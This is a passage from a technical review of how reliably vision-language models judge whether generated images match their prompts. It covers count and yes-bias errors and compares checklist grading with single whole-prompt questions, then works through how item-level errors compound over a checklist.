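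*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, found a smaller but still large effect. Its 554 pairs of images differ in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered multiple-choice questions about the images. Their average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones. People, who saw each image for a few seconds, scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on altered images, whereas errors from poor counting alone would be spread over many numbers.

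Accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, behind the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). A judge can correctly answer "four legs" for normal dogs without counting, so a test with only ordinary images cannot show whether the judge is checking the image.

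The models also gave the usual count more often when the image lacked a part (64% to 67% of cases) than when it had extra parts (22% to 36%). If this carries over to generated images, a judge is more likely to pass a hand with a missing finger than one with an extra finger.

Simple remedies helped a little. Warning the models that some images were altered and telling them to count only what was visible raised accuracy on altured images by 4.3 points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also added 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8. Replacing the animal's name with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models seem to recognise the animal from the picture and then recall the number. Vo and colleagues found that telling models to double-check barely improved their answers.

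Both studies chose images that contradict what a judge would expect to see, so the error rates they report are much higher than a judge's would be on an ordinary batch. But image models do produce this kind of fault. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) reports that vision-language models often overlook distorted human anatomy in generated images and sometimes explain it away as an optical illusion when they do mention it.

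### Questions that suggest their own answer

Checklist items usually ask about what should be in the image, so "yes" means a pass. A model with yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows, will therefore tend to pass faults. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias with pairs of nearly identical questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model from 2023, answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on three of the six benchmarks, although only about half of the correct answers were "yes". Even if it got every "yes" question right, it must have got roughly 80% of the "no" questions wrong.

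Chan and colleagues trace part of the bias to attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, much of the attention goes to the fixed text before the image, although this text carries little information about the question. When they moved that attention to the image and the question in the last quarter of the model's layers, the model answered "yes" less often and accuracy rose on five of the six benchmarks. Removing the attention without redirecting it did little. They suggest that the imbalance makes the model rely on a coarse impression of the input, which is often enough to recognise a landmark but not to tell "a clock left of three pigs" from "three pigs left of a clock".

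Newer models may have a weaker bias toward "yes", or a bias toward "no". *VaPR* (2025) reports a preference for "yes" in versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, including on questions where "no" was correct. Training the models to prefer better answers over slightly wrong ones reduced this bias, but the trained models then answered "no" more often than "yes". On a checklist, that would replace some false passes with false failures. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested language models on text alone and found a strong bias toward "yes" in some and toward "no" in others.

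A judge's tendency to pass too much is weak evidence of yes-bias. The KnowVis judges all leaned towards passing, but a model with no preference for "yes" could produce the same pattern if it answered "yes" whenever it detected no fault. Reversing the question so that "yes" reports the fault ("Is the number of pigs different from three?") would help separate the two explanations.

Hayes and colleagues designed *FineGRAIN* to avoid suggesting the answer. They sorted image models' mistakes into 27 failure modes, including wrong counts, colours on the wrong object, garbled text, impossible physics and ignored negation, and wrote 25 to 30 prompts to provoke each one. Flux and four Stable Diffusion models generated more than 3,750 images from these prompts, and people labelled whether each image showed the failure its prompt was meant to provoke.

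By those labels, Flux avoided the failure in 51% of its images and SDXL, the weakest model, in 21%. Difficulty varied widely between failure modes. Four of the five generators put the right colour on the right object more than 90% of the time, but none produced a correct image in the categories for counting and long text.

The automated grader works in three steps. For the prompt "three dogs", the language model Llama3-70B writes the question "How many dogs are in this image?", which does not reveal the expected number. The vision-language model Molmo-72B answers from the image, and Llama3-70B compares that answer with the prompt. The grader's verdicts agreed with people's on 67.4% of images, averaged over the failure modes. The comparison method, VQAScore, gives its model the full prompt and uses the probability that the image shows what the prompt describes. With a cut-off of 0.9, VQAScore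 agreed with people on 57.7% of images. Its agreement was below 30% for short and long text and highest for colour, at 84%.

Neither average is impressive, because people passed only about a third of all the images, and a judge that reported a failure every time would therefore agree with them about 67% of the time. This baseline is approximate, because Hayes and colleagues say they limited the comparison to prompts that some generators got right and others got wrong. In another test, with 750 prompts, Molmo-72B reached 76.5%, InternVL3-78B 75.5% and Pixtral-124B 74.2%.

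The grader came close to human performance on counting and long text, the two categories in which every image in the main results was wrong. High agreement there therefore means that the grader passed few faults, but we can't tell from it whether the grader would recognise a correct count.

When Hayes and colleagues also showed the vision-language model the original prompt, its accuracy dropped for some failure modes because it became more likely to confirm that the image matched. This matters for ComfyClaw, whose judge receives the user's prompt along with the checklist items. Even without the prompt, an item such as "Are there exactly three pigs?" reveals the desired answer, whereas "How many pigs are there?" does not. However, Vo and colleagues' results show that an open question does not protect against an expectation that comes from the picture.

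### Lenient instructions and shared blind spots

A judge may also pass a fault because its instructions allow it to. *VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes images for training vision-language models. The system writes a short statement of what each image should show, such as "The red cube is to the left of the blue sphere". Gemini 3 Pro then decides whether the image matches the statement "overall, ignoring minor details".

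An audit of 140 images found few false passes, although this wording seems likely to produce them. People judged 31 of the images to be wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro accepted only one of these (3.2%). It rejected ten of the 109 correct images (9.2%). The judge was therefore more likely to reject a correct image than to accept a wrong one, even though its instructions were lenient and the statement revealed the expected answer. One reason may be that a statement about a single fact contains few minor details to ignore. The audit covers one run, and with only 31 wrong images the true false-pass rate could be as high as about 17%. Zhou and colleagues do not compare the wording with a stricter one, so the effect of the instruction remains unknown.

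Some instructions are even more permissive. *VL-GenRM* (2025), which concerns judges of written answers about images, includes a prompt designed to catch false rejections. The prompt tells the judge to accept minor inaccuracies, missing details and plausible claims that it cannot verify. These rules may suit a loose description of a photograph, but a judge that applied them to the requirement "exactly three pigs" could reasonably treat a fourth pig as a minor inaccuracy.

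Different judges also tend to miss the same faults. In Bhatnagar's main experiment, people labelled two images for each of 398 prompts. One came from a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with reinforcement learning. The other was the image that InternVL3.5-8B rated most likely to match the prompt, out of 16 from the original model. Qwen3-VL-8B passed 95.0% of the correct images in both groups, but it passed 34.7% of the wrong images that InternVL3.5-8B had picked (41 of 118), compared with 18.8% of the wrong images from the trained model (18 of 96).

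Bhatnagar's explanation is that a vision-language model had already chosen each image over 15 others, so the remaining faults were often ones such models miss. The picker and the judge both contain a Qwen3 language model, which may have contributed to the false passes. But two other judges, one from another family and one four times as large, also passed the wrong picks. A false-pass rate measured on randomly chosen images can therefore underestimate the rate for images that another model has already selected.

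### Faults that are not in the image

There is less evidence on false failures. Gemini 3 Pro rejected 9.2% of correct images in Zhou and colleagues' audit, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 5.0% in Bhatnagar's, and the KnowVis judges failed 2% to 4% of the items that images met. It is unclear how many of these rejections were based on hallucinated faults. In one case from Zhou and colleagues' audit, Gemini 3 Pro rejected an image that correctly showed a forklift facing the camera. It could answer only "yes" or "no", so its reason is unknown. Counting invented faults requires comparing the judge's explanations with the images. ViVerBench includes a second scoring method that checks explanations, but its comparison of the nine leading models uses only their true-or-false answers.

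Expectation of what things usually look like is the best-measured mechanism that could make a judge report a fault that is not there. If a user asks for a dog with five legs and the generator draws one, a judge that counts four will report a missing leg. If the user asked for an ordinary dog, the same miscount would make the judge pass the five-legged image. The five models that Vo and colleagues tested gave the right number of legs for only 2.1% of animals with an extra leg. The effect in *CounterCount* is milder, with 22% to 36% of answers giving the usual count when parts had been added.

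This problem can stay hidden because image models have the same bias. Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings on its logo and often got the normal four. A judge biased toward counting four rings correctly fails those images, so it looks accurate. When the generator does draw five rings, the judge may still count four and reject a correct image.

Yes-bias can also make a judge report faults that are not there, if answering "yes" means reporting a fault. When a prompt excludes trees, *FineGRAIN* asks "Are there trees?", and for hands it asks whether there are any anatomical deformities. A model that favours "yes" should therefore report trees and deformities that do not exist, though this is inferred from the wording and has not been measured. For anatomy, Hayes and colleagues observed the opposite error, where the judge misses real deformities. This suggests that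 a bias towards normal anatomy can outweigh any bias towards "yes".

Overly literal reading is another likely cause. The *FineGRAIN* grader disagreed with people on more than half of the images in the "Surreal" category. This category is for bizarre elements that the prompt did not request, but the model is told to describe any surreal or fantastical elements in the image. One prompt is for a tarantula in glasses sitting an exam. A literal answer would include the tarantula, and the grader could then count the requested subject as a fault. Hayes and colleagues do not report how many of the errors were missed faults and how many were false reports, and they note that this category is less objective than the others.

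Some requirements are unclear even to careful people. In one part of Bhatnagar's study, two labellers disagreed on 5 of 55 prompts, and all five disputes were about how to read a colour or a count. They resolved these by agreeing on written rules. A judge given only the question "Is the pig pink?" has no such rule for a pig between pink and orange.

Judges can also penalise variation that should not matter. The clearest description comes from a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same place. In *Breaking Déjà Vu* (2026), Gemini and GPT-4.1 typically rejected true matches because a change of viewpoint had altered what was visible, such as the number of railway tracks or poles. Qwen often cited snow or seasonal light, although it was told to ignore them. A judge of generated images could similarly fail a correct clock because of an odd camera angle, and an instruction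 to disregard style may not prevent this.

The OmniVerifier paper describes "overly nitpicking judgments" as the core challenge in building its training data. Image models rarely satisfy every part of a complicated prompt, and words such as "serene" or "majestic" have no single correct depiction, so a judge looking for faults can almost always find one. The researchers therefore told GPT-5 to describe only clearly identifiable elements and to avoid speculation and subjective judgments. The same rule would make sense for checklists, where a question such as "Is the atmosphere serene?" invites an objection to almost any picture.

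The answer format may add to the pressure to report faults. ViVerBench's prompts call for an error only if the verdict is "false". ComfyClaw's judge has a detailed form for faults even when all items pass. Such a form probably encourages the model to fill it in, though an empty list may be the right response to a good image.

Some designers accept false failures on purpose. *DatBench* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check the official answers in a benchmark, and its prompt tells the model to mark an answer invalid when in doubt, on the grounds that losing a good example is better than keeping a bad one. This is reasonable when examples are plentiful, but in a generation loop the same rule would send a correct image back for repair whenever the judge was unsure.

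The table lists the more likely error for each kind of requirement. Several entries, marked in the table, are inferences from how the models behave on related questions.

| Requirement | Likelier error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small, blurred or partly hidden objects | Unclear; accuracy is low | Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.3% on the ViVerBench object task, people 93.8% |
| More than five objects | Unclear; counts become unreliable | Bhatnagar: Qwen3-VL-8B counted accurately to five, but not six or seven |
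| The usual number of parts, such as four legs | False pass | Vo and colleagues: five models passed about 75% of altered images |
| An unusual number of parts, such as five legs | False failure (inferred) | Vo and colleagues: five models counted an extra leg correctly in 2.1% of cases |
| The same attribute on every object in a group | False pass (inferred) | Vo and colleagues: 56% of wrong counts in the odd cell continued the grid's pattern |
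| Normal human anatomy | False pass | Hayes and colleagues: vision-language models often overlooked distortions |
| Position or facing direction | Either | Zhou and colleagues: Gemini 3 Pro accepted a boat pointing the wrong way and rejected a correct forklift |
| Exact written text | Unclear; strong judges do comparatively well | Gemini 2.5 Pro had 88.4% balanced accuracy on text in T2I-CoReBench |
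| Something that must be absent | False failure if the model favours "yes" (inferred) | Chan and colleagues: LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" over 90% of the time on three benchmarks |
| Surreal content | False failure (inferred) | Hayes and colleagues: the grader using Molmo-72B disagreed with people on more than half of the images |
| Physical realism | Unclear; accuracy is low | GPT-5 scored 77.5% on single images in ViVerBench, people 92.9% |

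## Does splitting the prompt into a checklist make grading more accurate?

Splitting the prompt into a checklist sometimes makes grading more accurate, but less reliably than the popularity of checklists suggests. When one model grades the same images both ways, a single question about the whole prompt often matches people's ratings at least as well as a checklist does. Checklists work best when the requirements can be checked separately and the list has few errors. They are also more practical in a generation loop, because failed items show the agent what to repair.

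### How the early checklists worked

*TIFA* set the pattern for checklist grading in 2023. Given the prompt "A photo of three dogs", the language model GPT-3 extracts the elements "photo", "three" and "dogs" and writes two questions about each. For "three", it writes "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with the options 1 to 4. Some of its questions were poor. For a wet dog on a beach next to the ocean, it wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, once with "beach" as the right answer and once with "ocean". A second language model therefore answers every question from the prompt alone, and *TIFA* drops any question where the second model's answer differs from GPT-3's. People found only 7 of 1,000 remaining questions unreasonable. A vision-language model then answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share it gets right.

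Researchers usually test such a score by comparing it with people's 1-to-5 ratings of whole images. Their main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the score and the ratings put the images in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. On 800 images from 160 prompts, now known as TIFA160, the method reached 0.60 with mPLUG-large as the judge. CLIPScore, an older method that turns the image and the text each into a list of numbers and compares the lists, reached 0.33. This was good evidence that asking questions works better than comparing lists of numbers, but it did not show that many questions work better than one.

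Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, found several kinds of error in these lists. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" covers two facts, so a "no" doesn't show which is wrong. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" count the same fact twice. Some lists left out part of the prompt or added things not in it. Judges also gave contradictory answers, for example that there was no motorcycle but the motorcycle was blue.

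The method has a language model break the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false. Each statement is about an object, an attribute, a relation between objects or a property of the whole image, such as its lighting. The language model then turns each statement into a yes/no question and records which questions depend on others. For example, if the judge finds no motorcycle in the image, the method skips the question about the motorcycle's colour and counts it as "no".

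Experts who checked the questions for 30 prompts found that 78.5% of TIFA's questions covered a single fact and 65.4% were unique, compared with 96.5% and 97.5% for the new method. Some of TIFA's duplication is deliberate, because it generates two questions about each element. The cleaner lists raised the correlation between checklist scores and people's ratings on TIFA160 from 0.43 to 0.57 with PaLI as the judge and from 0.35 to 0.46 with mPLUG-large. With InstructBLIP, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44.

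Skipping dependent questions made almost no difference to the correlation (0.571 with PaLI, against 0.570 without skipping), but it raised PaLI's agreement with people on individual questions from 65.2% to 73.8%. Contradictory answers can therefore affect a loop that acts on single items even when they barely change the average over the list.

Splitting the prompt did little for vague requirements, which are no easier to judge as separate items. PaLI agreed with people on 87.9% of questions from the TIFA160 prompts but only 47.6% of those from prompts that real users wrote for image models. The users' prompts ask for things like an "elegant" or "highly detailed" picture, and people disagree about these qualities too.

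*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Gecko, a method designed to improve coverage of the prompt and reduce invented questions. A language model first marks every word in the prompt that refers to something visible, then writes a question for each marked word. Another model removes questions that the prompt does not support. Gecko also uses the judge's probability for each answer, so a "yes" with low probability counts for less than one with high probability.

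Wiles and colleagues added these changes to TIFA one at a time, with PaLI as the judge. On prompts from existing datasets, the correlation with overall ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.34 with better coverage, to 0.42 with probabilities and to 0.51 with the filter. The filter also helped most on prompts written to test particular skills. Adding the changes in a different order might have altered how much each one appeared to help, but invented questions clearly made grading much less accurate.

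They also had people grade the same images in several ways. On the skill-testing prompts, annotators who answered checklist questions agreed more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 to 0.75, depending on the image model) than annotators who gave an overall rating (0.56 to 0.59). This is stronger evidence that narrow questions help people agree than the comparison between KnowVis and TIFA, which used different images. The results were mixed on the prompts from existing datasets, though.

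### One question about the whole prompt

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) presents VQAScore, which keeps the prompt whole instead of splitting it into a checklist. FineGRAIN's grader was later compared with this method. VQAScore inserts the full prompt into a single question, "Does this figure show '...'? Please answer yes or no", and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

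They argue that splitting a prompt loses how its parts fit together. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", the Davidsonian method generated questions such as "is the someone talking angrily?" and "is the someone talking on the phone?". Neither question makes clear which person it is about. If the picture shows a happy caller and an angry person talking nearby, the judge could answer "yes" to both questions, each time about a different person.

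Each example in Winoground, a benchmark built around this problem, pairs two images with two captions that mention the same things in different arrangements. A method gets credit only if it matches both captions and both images correctly. Guessing scores 16.7%, and people score 85.5%. With LLaVA-1.5 as the judge, VQAScore reached 29.8%, while three methods that split the prompt, including TIFA and the Davidsonian method, scored between 10.0% and 15.5%. With CLIP-FlanT5, which Lin and colleagues trained themselves, VQAScore reached 46.0% and the splitting methods scored between 9.8% and 16.0%.

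The difference was much smaller on more ordinary prompts. On DrawBench, where people labelled whether images matched their prompts, VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5 scored a matching image higher than a non-matching one 82.2% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the Davidsonian method with the same judge.

Yes-bias may have especially hurt the splitting methods. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the Davidsonian questions for Winoground whose correct answer was "no". A method that counts yeses can't tell two images apart if the judge answers "yes" to almost everything. VQAScore can still rank them if the judge is slightly more confident about one than the other.

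These comparisons changed several things at once. Besides leaving the prompt whole, VQAScore avoided badly written questions and used probabilities where some of the other methods used plain answers.

### Both approaches with the same judge

*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects using a newer judge, Qwen3.5-27B. With the same questions, replacing yes/no answers with probabilities raised the Winoground score from 48.5% to 64.8%. The way the questions were written mattered even more. The best checklist method scored 65.8% when the model wrote questions directly from the prompt, but 44.8% when it first extracted separate statements, as the Davidsonian method does. Asking a single question about the whole prompt scored 75.5%. Most of the apparent loss in accuracy from splitting therefore came from poor questions and all-or-nothing answers, but a gap of about ten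 points remained.

The table shows the main comparison. The first three columns give rank correlations with people's ratings, and the last two give accuracy. In NegBench, the judge has to pick the right caption for a photograph from four options, so guessing scores 25%. Some of the captions say that an object is absent.

| Method, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF | Winoground | NegBench |
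|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidsonian checklist, plain answers | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Checklist, probability of "yes" (Soft-TIFA) | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 64.8% | 19.1% |
| Checklist, expected answer taken from the prompt | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 | 65.8% | 88.3% |
| One question about the whole prompt (VQAScore) | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| Average of the previous two (DEPICT) | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 74.5% | 86.9% |

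The 19.1% on NegBench comes from a flaw in many checklists, which count "yes" as the right answer to every question. When a caption says that something is absent, the question often asks whether it is present. For these captions, the right answer to 87% of the questions was "no".

Ramos and colleagues fix this by having the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone. The item's score is the probability that the two answers agree:

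agreement = P(yes from image) × P(yes from prompt) + P(no from image) × P(no from prompt)

Suppose a prompt excludes cars, and the question is "Are there any cars?" If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.95 from the prompt and 0.90 from a correct image, the agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86. A method that always expects "yes" would score the same image 0.10. Questions the prompt doesn't clearly answer get less weight, which limits the harm from vague or invented items. But because one model gives both answers, a misconception can affect both and be counted as agreement.

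With that correction, checklists and the whole-prompt question are similar in accuracy. On GenAI-Bench, whose prompts involve counting, comparison and logic, the two methods ranked the images differently in only 19% of pairs. In those pairs, the whole-prompt question was right 53% of the time and the checklist 47%, while the average of their scores was right 60% of the time. Ramos and colleagues tested eleven judges on five benchmarks, and in 54 of the 55 combinations the average matched or beat the strongest of the older methods. The gains were small, though, and for Qwen3.5-27B they were statistically clear only on GenAI-Bench and NegBench.

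Averaging the whole-prompt score with a checklist score works only if the checklist is sound. When Ramos and colleagues did this with a checklist that always expects "yes", accuracy on NegBench fell from 84.7% with the whole-prompt question alone to 62.2%.

Of the three benchmarks with human ratings, TIFA160 is the only one where a checklist beats VQAScore, which may be due to the instructions its raters received. *TIFA* told them to base the rating on how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, and to treat everything about a missing object as missing too, so they were already applying a checklist. But Kamath and colleagues also found that Soft-TIFA matched human judgment better than VQAScore on the prompts in GenEval 2, so the rating instructions are probably not the only reason.

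Other comparisons that use the same judge for both methods are just as mixed. With Gemini Flash as the judge, Wiles and colleagues' checklist method correlated slightly better with overall ratings than VQAScore did on both of their prompt sets (0.58 against 0.54, and 0.59 against 0.57). At picking the better of two images, each method did better on one set.

*Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compares checklist grading with a single question about the whole prompt on TIFA160. It tests three open models, each of which wrote and answered its own questions. The checklist did better with Llama-3.2-11B (0.61, against 0.52 for the single question) and Molmo-7B (0.59 against 0.50), but the single question did better with the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B (0.68, against 0.61 for the checklist).

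The kind of prompt seems to matter at least as much as the size of the judge. On GenAI-Bench, the small Qwen3-VL-4B did far better with the whole-prompt question (0.63) than with Soft-TIFA's checklist (0.42), and Ramos and colleagues report that larger models mainly narrowed the gap. These results do not fit the rule that splitting helps weak judges and strong ones can do without it.

*JoLT* (2026) describes an image-generation method that deliberately adds objects and textures beyond the prompt. Judges that the paper classes as element-by-element ranked the method last for matching the prompt, but a holistic judge put it almost level with the best method, and people preferred it to two of three rivals. The paper's explanation is that the extra detail crowds the requested elements and makes individual checks fail. This could matter for ComfyClaw, whose agent also adds details. However, *JoLT*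 counts VQAScore as an element-by-element judge even though VQAScore uses a question about the whole prompt, so the results aren't a clean comparison of the two approaches.

*GenExam* (2025) tested images generated to answer exam-style questions from different academic subjects. GPT-5's scores, which combined correctness with visual plausibility, correlated well with five experts' ratings of 250 images, while VQAScore did not capture whether the images were correct. A diagram can match its description and still contain a factual error, so a single question may be too coarse for such images. But the two methods differed in more than the number of questions, so the result can't be attributed to splitting the prompt alone.

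### Errors that the list itself introduces

The prompt "a red cube on top of a blue sphere, no other objects" is short enough to check by eye, but it can be split badly in many ways. The checklist items below are invented examples of bad splits.

| Error | Item on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirement | Nothing about other objects | An image with an extra green cone passes |
| Duplicated requirement | "Is there a red cube?" and "Is the cube red?" | A wrong colour counts as two failures |
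| Ambiguous wording | "Is the cube above the sphere?" | A cube floating in the air may pass |
| Wrongly separated | "Is anything red?" and "Is anything blue?" | A blue cube on a red sphere passes |
| Too much in one item | "Is there a red cube on top of a blue sphere?" | A "no" does not show what to repair |
| Reversed answer | "Are there other objects?", with "yes" as a pass | The correct image fails and a cluttered one passes |
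| Invented requirement | "Is the background white?" | A correct image with a grey background fails |
| Unmet precondition | "Is the sphere blue?" when there is no sphere | The answer means nothing |

Several of these errors can occur together. Consider a checklist that covers only whether there is a cube, a sphere, something red, something blue and one object on top of another. The correct image would pass, but so would an image with the colours swapped, one with the sphere on top of the cube and one with a green cone in the corner, even if the judge answered all five questions correctly.

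The phrase "no other objects" is especially easy to leave out of a checklist because it names nothing to look for. When Ramos and colleagues extracted separate statements from NegBench captions containing negation, they got none from 47% of the captions. A generated question may also reverse the prompt's meaning. Wiles and colleagues describe a prompt that excluded cars, but the generated question asked whether there were cars. People who rated the whole image gave full marks to the pictures from three of the four image models, but the same pictures scored only 0.5 out of 1 when people answered the generated questions.

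A better list would be:

1. Is there a cube?
2. Is there a sphere?
3. Is the cube red?
4. Is the sphere blue?
5. Is the cube resting on top of the sphere?
6. Are the cube and the sphere the only objects in the image?

If there is no sphere, the judge should skip items 4 and 5. Item 6 still leaves open whether a table under the sphere counts as an object. That depends on what the user meant, so splitting the prompt further won't settle it.

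Even this list depends on item 6, which rules out other objects. Without it, suppose the image shows a blue cube on top of a blue sphere, with a red cube beside them. There is a cube, one cube is red, the sphere is blue, and a cube is resting on it, so items 1 to 5 could all get a "yes" although no red cube is on the sphere. The question "Is the red cube resting on top of the blue sphere?" would catch the error, but it combines several facts, which Cho and colleagues tried to avoid. A loop can use both kinds of question, with small items to locate a fault and a combined one to catch parts that are correct separately but combined wrongly.

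### Writing the list is harder than answering it

In *Automatic Evaluation for Text-to-image Generation*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied whether splitting the prompt could help MiniCPM-V-2.6, a small open model, grade as well as GPT-4o. The small model graded about as well as GPT-4o when GPT-4o supplied the objects and attributes to check. When it had to extract them itself, its performance dropped sharply. It sometimes refused, left things out or repeated itself, as when it listed spoons over and over for a kitchen sink full of dishes.

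T2I-Eval, a system by Tu and colleagues, grades images in three stages. GPT-4o first extracts the objects, attributes and relations from the prompt and writes questions about them. It then describes the image and answers the questions. Finally, it compares the answers with the prompt, explains each result and scores it from 0 to 10. These scores feed into an overall score. Tu and colleagues ran this process on 14,000 images and used the output to train MiniCPM-V-2.6.

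The trained model's rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.580, compared with 0.510 for a second copy trained to score images directly in the style of an earlier method called VIEScore. Splitting the task into simpler subtasks therefore helped the smaller model in this test, but it made almost no difference for the stronger GPT-4o, which reached 0.557 with the three stages and 0.555 with direct scoring. However, the human annotators had followed the same three-stage procedure, which may have favoured the models that used it.

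Tu and colleagues then removed parts of the process from GPT-4o and measured the effect on 150 images.

| Version of the process | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| All three stages | 0.505 |
| Scores given without written answers | 0.484 |
| No description of the image | 0.459 |
| Answering and scoring combined | 0.404 |
| No extraction of objects and attributes | 0.332 |

Extraction mattered most in T2I-Eval, which seems to contradict Ramos and colleagues' finding that extracting statements first makes the questions worse. But T2I-Eval also uses the extracted facts as the answer key, so removing them takes away both the plan for the questions and the expected answers. Ramos and colleagues kept the full prompt as the source of the expected answers.

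Combining answering and scoring also lowered the correlation. Tu and colleagues think a judge that knows the prompt includes "black cat" may answer "black" without checking the picture. Hayes and colleagues saw the same effect in FineGRAIN, and it could affect ComfyClaw's judge too.

### All items in one call, or one call per item?

ComfyClaw's judge answers the whole checklist at once, while GEMS asks one question at a time. There is little evidence on which is more accurate. The clearest measurement comes from T2I-Eval, where Tu and colleagues trained one version of MiniCPM-V-2.6 to answer all the questions together and another to answer each separately. The version that answered separately correlated more strongly with people's ratings (0.580, compared with 0.392).

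That difference is large, but it is a poor guide to how a strong judge would perform. The two versions were trained differently, and Tu and colleagues chose separate answers because small open models struggled to produce all of them at once. A model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 can keep track of the items in a ten-item form, but we don't know whether its answers would still be less accurate than ten separate ones. A simple test would be to give the same judge the same images and items both ways and compare each set of answers with human labels.

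There are plausible arguments for asking the checklist questions in a single call and for asking them separately. In a single call, an early mistake can influence later answers. If the judge has decided that the cube is red, it may be more inclined to find the rest of the picture correct. But seeing its earlier answers can also keep the judge from contradicting itself, for example by reporting that there is no sphere and then calling the sphere blue. Separate calls avoid this influence, but the software must then handle dependencies between questions itself.

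Grading each item in a separate call also takes more compute. With ten items and five attempts, it means 50 calls instead of five, and the judge has to process the image each time. A reasonable compromise would be to grade everything in one call and then ask separately about the items that decide whether the image is accepted, though this has not been measured either.

### When splitting is worth it

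Research on written answers shows that a checklist's usefulness depends heavily on the individual list. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, on text-only tasks with six ways of writing checklists. Each model judged every case ten times without a checklist, and the researchers added one only where that model's verdicts varied.

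This selective use brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist method when the task was to choose the better of two answers. It brought no significant improvement when the task was to score a single answer from 1 to 5, which is closer to grading one image. Six of the eight models were worst at choosing between answers when they had no checklist. In scoring, nearly every model did worst with one of the checklists, so a poorly chosen checklist could be worse than none. No method of writing checklists was best in every case.

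The researchers also removed items one at a time, with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. In checklists that had made the judge's scores agree less with human ratings, about 40% of the items contributed to the drop, though usually only slightly. Yet the researchers considered more than 85% of a sample of these harmful items usable, and most of those overlapped with items that people had written for the same task. A valid requirement can lower agreement if the human raters paid little attention to it when giving their overall ratings.

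The same caution applies to the image studies, most of which measure how well a score reproduces people's overall ratings. A user who asked for exactly three pigs wants to know whether there are three, and a checklist could answer that question better without matching the ratings any more closely. Tests of single items, such as KnowVis, measure the accuracy of the answers directly but include no whole-prompt question for comparison.

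For a loop that generates and grades images, the evidence favours splitting the prompt when its requirements can each be true or false independently, such as a count, a material or a piece of text. The evidence is weaker for prompts whose meaning depends on arrangement, and for subjective words such as "elegant". The checklist should come from a capable model, keep each attribute attached to its object and state which answer counts as a pass. The judge's probabilities are worth using if they are available, since plain yes/no answers to the same questions scored 16 points lower on Winoground.

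Adding one question about the whole prompt takes little extra compute and catches some of the errors that the checklist items miss. This question should cover only whether the image matches the prompt, unlike ComfyClaw's overall score, which also covers visual quality. The checklist is still needed because a low probability of "yes" on the whole-prompt question doesn't show the agent what to repair.

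Splitting may help most on very long prompts, but the comparisons barely cover them. On the three benchmarks with human ratings, Ramos and colleagues' checklists averaged about five questions per prompt. A single prompt in T2I-CoReBench can call for 25 objects, and one "yes" or "no" for the whole image seems unlikely to reliably reflect one missing object.

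## How do item errors add up over a whole checklist?

A judge that rarely makes mistakes on single items can still misjudge many whole images. The number it misjudges depends mainly on the length of the checklist and the rule for combining item verdicts into one decision.

### When every item must pass

Under a strict pass, the judge accepts an image only if it answers yes to every item. Let b be its false-failure rate and m the number of items, and assume for now that errors on different items are independent. The judge then accepts an image that meets every requirement with probability

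(1 − b)^m

With b = 5% and m = 8, the probability that a perfect image passes is 0.95^8, or about 66%. The judge therefore rejects about a third of perfect images, even though it grades 95% of their items correctly.

If an image fails exactly one requirement, the judge accepts it only by passing that item wrongly, with probability a, and passing all the others:

a × (1 − b)^(m − 1)

With a = 30% and the same eight items, the judge misses the real fault and passes the image in about 21% of cases. In another 9%, it misses the real fault but still rejects the image because it wrongly fails a different item.

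The table applies both formulas to lists of different lengths. The last column also assumes that the image model meets each item 90% of the time. The judge then correctly passes an item in 85.5% of cases and wrongly passes it in 3%, so 96.6% of its passes are correct. An accepted image meets all m items only if all m passes are correct.

| Items | Perfect images accepted | Images with one fault accepted | Accepted images that are perfect |
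|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 26% | 87% |
| 8 | 66% | 21% | 76% |
| 12 | 54% | 17% | 66% |
| 20 | 36% | 11% | 50% |

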